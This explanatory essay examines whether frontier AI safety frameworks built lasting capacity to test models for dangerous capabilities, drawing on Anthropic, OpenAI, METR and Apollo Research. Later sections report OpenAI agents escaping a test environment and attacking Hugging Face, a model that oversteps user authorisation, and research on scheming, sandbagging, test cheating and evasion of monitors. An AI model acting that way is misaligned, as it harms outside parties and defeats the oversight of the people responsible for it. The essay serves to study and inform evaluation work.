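# Did frontier safety frameworks build a lasting capacity to test AI for dangerous capabilities?

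## The claim, and what would make it true

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it introduced the idea behind these policies.

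Most of the debate about frontier safety frameworks is over whether a company would keep its promise to hold back a profitable model. Frameworks can also be defended on the grounds that they gave companies, outside evaluators and governments a reason to build the means of testing AI for dangerous capabilities, and that those means remain. This defence does not depend on companies keeping that promise. Judging it requires knowing how a framework works.

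### One threshold, from policy to safeguard

A typical framework requires a developer to have certain protections in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections are required. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches this threshold when it can significantly assist people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons.

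That wording doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. *The current state of RSPs*, a survey written when RSPs were a little over a year old, said that the companies behind the three leading frameworks had named their thresholds without making them measurable, because good tests for a dangerous capability are hard to design in advance. The measuring is done with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm.

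Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran several tests for dangerous capabilities. The most direct was an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. Based on its own threat analysis, Anthropic judged that a model would add significant risk if it multiplied scores by five or more, and that risk would stay acceptable if it multiplied them by 2.8 or less.

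The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a factor of 2.53. That is below the line of 2.8, and every participant made critical errors. But Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The arithmetic supports its caution, because a control group average 2.5 points lower would have put the factor at 2.8, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points for each average.

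The remaining tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic took as a sign of the dangerous capability, and 0.72 on a second, which fell in the inconclusive range. It outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold for concern of 27.

Anthropic had no clear answer, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. It added classifiers, separate AI models that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow class of weapons information, and paid outsiders to report ways around them. It also tightened its defences against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), partly by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer,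 explained that the company was not claiming to know the model was dangerous, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

OpenAI reported a firmer finding in September 2026, when it announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on an existing benchmark for writing software exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new test set from twenty recently disclosed flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown vulnerabilities and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened them.

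### What it takes to run such a test

A model may fail a test it is capable of passing because it refuses the question or lacks a tool that a real attacker would have. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. According to METR, the usual techniques are further training so that the model stops refusing or does better at the task, better prompts, software that lets it act in several steps, and access to tools such as web search. Even then, the result is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", as OpenAI's framework, quoted by METR, puts it. Someone may later find a better method. A low score after little elicitation is therefore poor evidence of safety, and elicitation costs money.

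Evaluation capacity has five parts: people, tests, computing infrastructure and money, access to the models, and a way for the results to affect decisions. The Opus 4 case drew on all five. Anthropic found the specialists in biological weapons it needed largely outside the company, at Deloitte and at SecureBio, which designs biosecurity evaluations. It also needed participants, rubrics and questions, an earlier experiment on how novices and experts answer those questions, and software in which the model could work as an agent. The tests required a version of Claude without safeguards, which only Anthropic could supply. The results mattered because the company had tied them in advance to a decision about release.

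No single organisation needs to have all of this. Anthropic does not run its own nuclear evaluations. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has assessed Claude models since February 2024 and, to protect secrets, gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. The testing requires both the government's expertise and Anthropic's model, so neither could do it alone.

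Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee the more demanding kinds of testing. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked for uplift trials at seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported one. Four of the other six also had frameworks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). They may have run trials without reporting them, but on the public record, having a framework was not enough to ensure that a developer ran one.

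### Where the claim comes from

The closest thing to an original statement of the claim is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), written when the organisation was still called ARC Evals. METR proposed that a good policy should cover five things: which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue scaling, what protections are needed until then, how to test for those capabilities, what to do if they outrun the protections, and how outsiders can check compliance. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be sufficient, but it valued them partly because developers would gain experience running the tests and outsiders would criticise the policies. Once more than one company had a policy that had worked in practice, its methods and staff ("people to hire") would become "immensely valuable resources" for later regulation.

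That is close to a claim about capacity, but it is a hope about the future and depends on the policies being strong. METR also warned that the science of these evaluations was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught real danger without constant false alarms.

In an earlier version of the post, preserved in a copy titled *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, METR said it looked forward to advancing the science of evaluation to help companies carry out these policies. This is consistent with the policies giving evaluators a reason to improve their tests, but also with an organisation that already tested models proposing policies in which its tests would matter. Both may be true, and how much credit the frameworks deserve depends a good deal on the balance between them.

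Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023, later joined Anthropic, and led the rewrite of its policy published in February 2026. Speaking for himself at that time, he gave three goals for the original effort. The first was a "forcing function", a public target that a company would be embarrassed to miss, so that it would build safeguards with some urgency. The second was to try out practices that could feed into regulation. The third was to move people towards a shared understanding of the risks and of what might reduce them. On the third, he said there was already a lot of interest in testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and he hoped frameworks would tie the tests more closely to threat models, the worked-out accounts of how a capability would lead to harm.

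This remark makes it harder to credit frameworks with the testing itself. Karnofsky does make a strong causal claim elsewhere, but it is about safeguards, not testing. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for weapons purposes without something very much like its policy.

Anthropic's own account also leaves out building evaluation capacity. When it published the new policy, Anthropic (2026) described four hopes it had held for the old one: the policy would compel the company to treat safeguards as conditions of launch; it would encourage competitors to adopt similar policies; its thresholds would supply evidence to persuade companies and governments to act; and governments would help with protections too difficult for one firm. Anthropic considers the first two hopes largely fulfilled, and notes that California, New York and the European Union have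 begun to require frameworks of some kind. It reports much less success with the thresholds because, it says, the science of evaluation cannot yet settle whether a model has crossed one. A supporter's review attached to another copy of METR's post, *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, praises planning ahead, coordination between companies, transparency, and commitments that sceptics can also accept, but does not mention capacity either.

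None of these defenders says outright that frameworks built the means of testing. The claim is reconstructed from their arguments, so they should not be held to its wording. It is still worth stating as strongly as possible, because it is plausible and, if true, would mean that the frameworks achieved something even though they disappointed in other ways.

The argument is that a promise to add protections once a model can do something dangerous means little until somebody can tell whether the model can do it. On this view, each framework created a recurring need for tests, often before a product could launch. Companies hired staff to meet that need and turned to outside specialists for the skills they lacked. This gave governments practices to copy and experienced people to recruit. The skills, tests and working relationships don't disappear when a company weakens its framework, so the frameworks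 could fail as promises and still leave the world better able to find out what AI systems can do.

### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The capacity exists, in all five of its parts.
2. Frameworks caused a substantial part of it.
3. It would survive a weakening of the frameworks.
4. It can assess systems that surpass human experts.

They are separate claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. Lists of evaluations and of the organisations that run them are evidence of whether the capacity exists, but they provide little evidence of what caused it. The list of model evaluations in METR's *Featured Research* begins with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, six months before the first framework. METR's September post noted that several companies had already committed to test their systems for self-replication, in an announcement by the White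 House. METR has since evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, without the involvement of either, and neither is among the twelve publishers of frameworks. Some testing would clearly have happened without frameworks. How much is harder to say, since most of the growth came after September 2023 and frameworks may have driven a large share of it. The counterfactual share is the part of today's capacity that would be missing if nobody had adopted a framework, and it is what we need to estimate.

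Even if that share is large, the capacity might be fragile precisely because frameworks produced it. A team that tests whether a launch needs stricter protections has a weaker case for its budget once the company is no longer committed to acting on the results. Karnofsky, however, thinks the company can be more honest about risk when less depends on each finding. Under Anthropic's old policy, he says, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, and he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. If he is right, a weaker commitment could lead the company to consider test results more fairly, even while reducing its incentive to fund the tests. But he is defending a change he led, and the test of it is what the company goes on to fund and publish.

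The capacity could also last but stop being useful. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on a set of virology questions on which human experts average 22.1%. An older Claude model had already beaten the experts, so Anthropic treated the test as saturated, meaning that scores were now too high to show that a dangerous ability was absent. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. Given these results, Anthropic could not make a strong argument that risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Slower studies in real laboratories gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models arrived before the studies finished.

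Well-funded teams with good access might therefore test for years and report each time that they cannot rule the danger out. That answer has some value, since it led to stricter protections for Opus 4, but only because Anthropic had committed beforehand to treat doubt as a reason for caution. The less the tests can settle, the more their usefulness depends on such a commitment, yet the claim is true only if testing can do without that part of a framework.

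## Evaluation teams inside the developers

Only a developer has full access to its models, so most testing for dangerous capabilities begins with its own staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ran such tests before they published a framework, but not long before.

| Developer | First published tests | Dedicated team | First framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023, on GPT-4 | Preparedness, October 2023 | December 2023 |
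| Anthropic | July 2023, on biology | Frontier Red Team, 2022 | September 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | March 2024, on Gemini 1.0 | Research group active by May 2023 | May 2024 |

### How the testing began

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month red-teaming project (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) on biological weapons, which finished about two months before the company published its framework. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tried to get dangerous information from its model through a secure interface without the usual monitoring. They found that the model sometimes produced expert-level knowledge. Anthropic judged that this help to an attacker was probably small but growing fast, and that the risk could become real within two to three years.

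The company finished the project with more experiments to run than it had at the start. It singled out one that would measure how much a model speeds up someone trying to do harm, compared with a search engine, which is close to the uplift trial it ran on Opus 4 two years later. It had also already added classifiers to its public model to make weapons information harder to piece together. The most direct test and the main safeguard in the Opus 4 case therefore both had forerunners that predate the framework.

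OpenAI tested its models for dangerous capabilities before it had a team dedicated to this. For the GPT-4 system card, the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, it recruited more than fifty outside experts to probe the model, and METR checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. In October 2023 the company announced a Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry of MIT, and assigned it to write a policy on catastrophic risks. That policy became the Preparedness Framework two months later. The team and the framework were parts of one plan, so it makes little sense to ask which caused the other. In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an uplift trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference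 was not statistically significant.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed testing for dangerous capabilities well before the company had a framework. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and co-authors, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that developers should run such tests and let the results guide decisions about training, release and security. The paper contained most of the logic of a framework and came out four months before the first one. Mary Phuong and colleagues then tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion, cyberattacks, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) reported no strong dangerous capabilities but some early warning signs. It has more than twenty authors, which gives a rough idea of how many people the company could call on, but not of how many worked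 on evaluation full time.

The frameworks added a schedule for testing. By late 2024 Anthropic's policy required tests at least every six months. OpenAI's required them whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. A project like Anthropic's in 2023 can end when the experts leave, but a company that has to test every few months has a reason to keep permanent staff. Testing began before the frameworks, so they were not its origin, but it is unclear how much of its growth they explain.

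### Sizes, departures and reorganisations

The permanent staff were few. In December 2024, Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had 11 people. Nine months later, *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) put the number at about 15, including a bioengineering specialist and three physicists. The team ran thousands of tests on possible misuse in biology and cybersecurity and on what models could do autonomously. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) draws on work across four model releases in one year. A team this size can't do everything itself, and for the Opus 4 trial Anthropic found participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, according to Future of Life Institute.

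Anthropic placed the team in its policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark, and told it to publicise its findings. Goldman reports that the equivalent groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sit closer to research and technical security. Jen Weedon, who researches red-teaming at Columbia University, told her that a team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives, and that Anthropic's choice probably gives it leverage in Washington. The arrangement separates the testers somewhat from the people who build the models, but it may also bias them towards findings that are worth announcing.

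OpenAI's team has had a more troubled history. The company later moved Madry to work on AI reasoning, and other researchers left soon afterwards, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. In 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $550,000 plus equity. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had spent the previous nine months at Anthropic.

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff that he was leaving, and the company put its safety teams under a new vice president responsible for both research and safety. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the change in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, saying he wanted safety work to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That aim is reasonable, because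 a team that sees a model only at the end of development can do little except delay it. But the reorganization also means that the testers answer to someone who is responsible for research progress.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still exists. An update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) shows that the two accounts differ less than they appear to. In both, senior staff in separate teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on AI systems that improve themselves. The article also mentions the change alongside OpenAI's earlier closure of three other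 teams, Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Those closures may reflect the company's priorities, but testing for dangerous capabilities was not the main work of any of the three teams.

OpenAI kept testing after the July change. On 1 September it announced that it had run further evaluations and now placed Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the people, tests and computers were evidently still there. But a company can lose other things in such a reorganisation, namely a single group that sees all the risks together and a leader with the standing to insist on them. Five weeks is too short to tell whether OpenAI lost either.

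The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of uplift trials is limited evidence on whether developers that adopted frameworks early test more than those that adopted them late or not at all. It lists a trial only at Anthropic, so it doesn't separate OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted frameworks early, from Meta and xAI, which published theirs in 2025, or from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which had none at the time. It also omits OpenAI's January 2024 trial and covers only one kind of test, which is expensive.

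### From a threat model to a sign-off

Anthropic's recent system cards show what a team must do each time it judges a threshold. The company now divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can help produce known weapons, and CB-2 if it can help produce new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2.

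The threat model behind CB-2 is that a capable model might supply the expertise needed to develop a new weapon, which very few people have. Questions with known answers are a poor test of this, because developing a new weapon means doing something nobody has done before. So Anthropic gives the model to teams of experts, sets them a difficult research problem and has graders judge what they produce.

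*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the results for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths, with sixteen participants in each. Thirteen in the bacteriophage scenario and fourteen in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited papers that were only loosely relevant, and it overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

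The estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models released about two months apart, but the plans remained poor. Both results are partly matters of opinion, since the graders estimated the time saved and the participants guessed what they could have done alone.

Elicitation is another source of doubt. The teams reported serious practical problems, some caused by the product and its tools rather than the model, so a determined group with better software might get more out of the same model. For some tests, Anthropic also uses a "helpful-only" variant, which has had less safety training and so refuses less. For the Opus 5.5 card, it used one to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. Someone has to make and secure these variants for every model that needs them.

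The company then has to decide what the results mean. For the Opus 4 uplift trial, it had set numerical cutoffs in advance. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card instead bases the CB-2 judgement on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. This makes sensible use of what the testers already know, but a series of models, each only modestly better than the last, can cross a threshold without any single step looking large enough to count. thezvi agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. He doubts that the method will give warning before the model that finally matters.

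Under the policy that governed the Opus 4 decision, staff set out their evidence in a report, and the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer then decided, without a vote from anyone outside the company. Jared Kaplan was both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science officer.

This work depends on people who stay from one model to the next. Anthropic had to run a similar exercise twice to compare 8.4 days with 15, and someone had to record the old weaknesses for it to say that they persist. It also has to find specialists and graders at short notice, keep the sensitive material secure and finish before the launch. A company could hire consultants for a single exercise, but it would struggle to build such a series from scratch for each release.

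### What the results have changed

Test results have led developers to delay launches and add safeguards, though those results were seldom conclusive. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's red team learned that a controlled trial suggested a forthcoming Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours on the data without settling the question. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days, then released it without the stricter protections, according to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which draws on an investigation by TIME.

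Three months later, similar uncertainty over Opus 4 led Anthropic to activate those protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Framework tests drove both decisions. The second also created more work for evaluators, because the company now had to show that the protections worked. Anthropic's report on its deployment safeguards covers large-scale red-teaming of earlier classifiers, separate tests of the versions it meant to release, and an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards).

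OpenAI's "High" designations also began as precautions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* mentions that rating. In both cases the framework defined the rating and its consequences, and OpenAI chose to apply it before the test results were conclusive.

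Astra's designation as Critical is the firmest result on record. OpenAI had warned in August 2026 that the model might reach the threshold, and its further evaluations confirmed that it did. The framework test worked roughly as intended, but OpenAI was also under pressure from events outside the test programme. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising the Preparedness Framework itself, and that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Besides the tests of Astra's capabilities, OpenAI had evidence from the breach that its models would do damage without anyone asking them to, which probably made the extra computing easier to accept.

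OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra had a different basis. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Those tests measured behaviour, so no capability threshold stopped the launch. The framework may still have played a part. Its original version required dependable evidence that a model with Critical capabilities would not start dangerous tasks on its own initiative, and such evidence would be hard to produce for a model that oversteps its instructions. But a company without a framework might also hesitate to sell such a model.

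OpenAI did release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, after adding monitoring and further alignment checks. It is the first model OpenAI has offered outside the company that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also by thezvi. Thresholds in these frameworks therefore serve more to trigger added safeguards than to block release.

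Some of the largest recent commitments to safety did not follow a test. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. The projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They may well help the testers, but the employees who moved can't be counted as growth in the evaluation team, which had about 15 members a year earlier.

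### The pressure to find nothing

These decisions are the visible ones. When a company concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold, it usually carries on as planned, and outsiders seldom learn how close the call was, which is why Karnofsky's testimony about the pressure inside Anthropic matters. The company's early *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment if it could not meet the safeguards for a given level. By his account, there was pressure on judgements about whether safeguards were on track as well as on findings about capabilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. He was close enough to know, but he had advised on the decisions he was judging.

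The pressure he describes was greater at higher thresholds. The extra classifiers and tighter security that ASL-3 required were manageable for Anthropic, so it could admit that Opus 4 might need them. The next levels seemed to require protection against state-backed attacks. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. Yet the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. A finding that a model had reached them could have stopped the business.

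This makes the record of precautionary decisions less reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged dangerous capabilities mainly when they had safeguards that let them release the model anyway. They may have tested honestly and prepared safeguards for dangers they saw coming, or they may tend to recognise a danger once doing so is not too disruptive. Astra is some evidence against the second explanation, because OpenAI accepted delays and heavy use of computing power. But outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right by counting how often the companies report dangerous capabilities.

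Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in February 2026, which should have relieved some of the pressure. Its judgements on AI research since then are an early check on whether it did. One sign Anthropic looks for is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI development. In September it reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with its view. thezvi reports that METR later estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the relevant threshold, and thezvi thinks it could not have been confident of that.

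METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, though one he considers close in ability, so it does not prove Anthropic wrong. The contrast with Opus 4 is still uncomfortable, because Anthropic applied the stricter protections to that model even though its uplift trial result was on the safe side of the company's threshold.

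## Independent evaluators and their growth

METR, a nonprofit with fewer than fifty full-time staff, produced the outside estimate of Anthropic's pace. It is an independent evaluator, an organisation outside both the developers and government that assesses AI models or the safety practices around them. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview employees, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Neither METR nor Apollo Research, the other evaluator that developers use most visibly, existed five years earlier.

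### How METR began

Beth Barnes tested models at OpenAI before she founded METR. She helped set safety targets there and checked code-writing models for unintended behaviour before release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. She left in the summer of 2022, after three years. She later told TIME that she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside.

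She started the project alone within the Alignment Research Center, an AI-safety organisation, and it took the name ARC Evals. By March 2023 it had tested GPT-4 and Claude. METR's *Updates* record that ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave the Alignment Research Center, published its proposal for responsible scaling policies a week later, and became METR, an independent nonprofit, on 4 December.

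Frameworks did not lead to METR's founding. METR ran its first tests before the first framework existed, and neither of the reasons Barnes gave for founding the organisation involved frameworks. They may still be responsible for much of its size, because almost all of its money and staff came after the first framework.

Barnes first tested whether a model could copy itself by earning money, buying computing power with it, and using that to run more copies. She gave TIME two reasons for starting there. A system that could do this might be impossible to turn off, and testing for it takes less specialised knowledge than testing for help with biological weapons. A few capable programmers can build a test of autonomy without the specialists that a virology test requires.

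On a recruitment page, METR said this early work had made it normal to test for self-replication, citing the developers' pledge to the White House as an example, and had inspired the developers' own evaluation efforts. METR has reason to present its record favourably to applicants. But if these claims are even partly right, evaluators had some influence on the companies before there were any frameworks.

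METR has since widened its work. By March 2024 it was testing whether models could carry out complex tasks on the internet without supervision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents tests that bear on whether models can speed up AI research. METR also studies whether AI agents can evade the systems that monitor them, and it now reviews companies' risk reports and investigates incidents.

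### Apollo Research and its investors

Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research in 2023 and runs it. The organisation specialises in testing for scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its developers. Scheming needs its own tests because a scheming model could undermine other evaluators' tests by hiding an ability or by behaving well only while it believes someone is watching.

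In its first year Apollo presented its work at the British government's AI Safety Summit. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release, and published what it calls the first evidence that leading models can scheme. In 2025 it studied with OpenAI how to reduce such behaviour, and ran evaluations "for all major labs", according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. That phrase is the company's own and comes without a list of the labs. Still, it marks a change from March 2024, when TIME described METR as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading developers. (TIME's description overlooks the biosecurity experts who had worked with Anthropic the year before.)

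Apollo began under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that handles money and legal duties for a newer project. Philanthropic foundations supported it, and it had told them that it might one day change its form. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors and earn profits but has a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside valuation and raised money from investors led by 50Y.

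Apollo's stated reason was that it saw a fast-growing market for its research and evaluations and doubted that a nonprofit could serve it at scale. Frameworks may have created some of this demand, but Apollo also expects every business that uses AI agents to want protection from those agents. It has set up a separate product team, whose first tool, Watcher, monitors coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research.

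This gives Apollo a source of income that does not depend on donors or on any developer's framework. It also creates a new conflict of interest, because Apollo wants to sell its product first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, including some whose models it evaluates. To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The second seat will exist only when the board grows to six. The board now has three directors, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first reserved seat, which gives his objections some authority but does not stop the other two from outvoting him.

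### Who can test what

Other organisations fill gaps that METR and Apollo leave, above all in biology and cybersecurity.

| Organisation | Form | Specialism |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomous work, acceleration of AI research, evasion of monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Scheming |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Help with biological weapons |
| Irregular | Security company | Cyberattacks |
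| Transluce | Nonprofit | Tools for examining how models behave |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | Research institute | Standards for outside evaluation |

Biology is the hardest of these fields for outsiders to enter. SecureBio could help Anthropic test Opus 4 because it had people who knew which steps in making a weapon are difficult and which answers would significantly help someone make one. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, also tests mainly for misuse. In 2024 it joined METR in a project called Canary, in which METR covered autonomous behaviour. Cybersecurity is easier to enter, and METR's work on autonomy overlaps with Irregular's because it includes finding and exploiting software flaws.

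METR's and Apollo's work also overlaps. METR has published MALT, a collection of examples in which models cheat on a test or deliberately underperform, and both organisations work on monitoring AI agents. In these areas one evaluator could check another's findings, but neither could check SecureBio's virology findings without hiring people with different expertise.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is concerned with how evaluators should work. Its director of standards, Patricia Paskov, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that developers use evaluations to test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it. Outsiders bring specialised knowledge to this process and think of ways to probe a system that its developers have missed. Anthropic, for example, depends on biosecurity specialists.

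METR has also helped produce standards, data and software that others can use without it. It contributed to STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, and to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute has used METR's MALT dataset to compare monitors. In 2026 METR released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, whose intended users include at least one government unit (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). All of these would remain if METR closed, but somebody would have to keep them up to date as models improve.

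### Money has grown faster than staff

METR publishes more about its size than the other evaluators do, so its growth is the easiest to follow.

| Date | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 20 | |
| October 2024 | | About $17 million through the Audacious Project |
| Whole of 2024 | | $13.6 million in contributions |
| April 2026 | 30 | |
| Six months to August 2026 | About 35 | About $71 million in commitments |
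| October 2026 | Fewer than 50 | |

The Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large philanthropic projects, raised about $38 million for Canary. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* puts METR's share at about $17 million. This was the first funding on an institutional scale for METR, the leading outside evaluator, and it came a year after the first framework.

In October 2026, CNBC compared the $71 million in commitments with METR's 2024 contributions, as reported in its tax filing. The commitments were more than five times as large and were made in half the time, but they are promises of money, which donors may spread over several years. METR's share of the Audacious grant, for example, was larger than all the contributions in the 2024 filing, so some of it must fall outside the 2024 figure.

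Even with that caution, the growth is large. In late 2025, METR told donors that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in the coming year, or about $15 million in total. The $71 million is nearly five times that amount. METR plans to spend it on testing autonomous capabilities, tracking whether AI systems improve themselves, evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks, and investigating incidents.

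The donors also made most of these promises before independent evaluation became a political cause. METR announced the total on 14 August 2026, four weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents and about a month before Anthropic's chief executive called for evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause around the time the six months began, which evidently did not deter donors.

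METR's staff has roughly doubled since March 2024, while its fundraising has grown several times over. A New York Times profile, reprinted by The Indian Express as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, put the staff at 30 in April 2026. In November, METR's website listed just over 30 technical and operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff, which is consistent with CNBC's figure of fewer than 50.

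METR's published output grew sooner. Its website lists one risk assessment for 2023, three for 2024, eleven for 2025 and seven for the first nine months of 2026. It lists none between the test of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and a test of GPT-4o in August 2024, a period in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their frameworks. METR was building tests and hiring in those months, but the first frameworks were not immediately followed by many published outside evaluations.

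Commercial testing has also attracted money. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, grew from eight employees to about thirty in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. It measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, which helps customers choose a product. Little of that growth adds to the capacity to test for dangerous capabilities, though Vals AI probably hires some of the same engineers.

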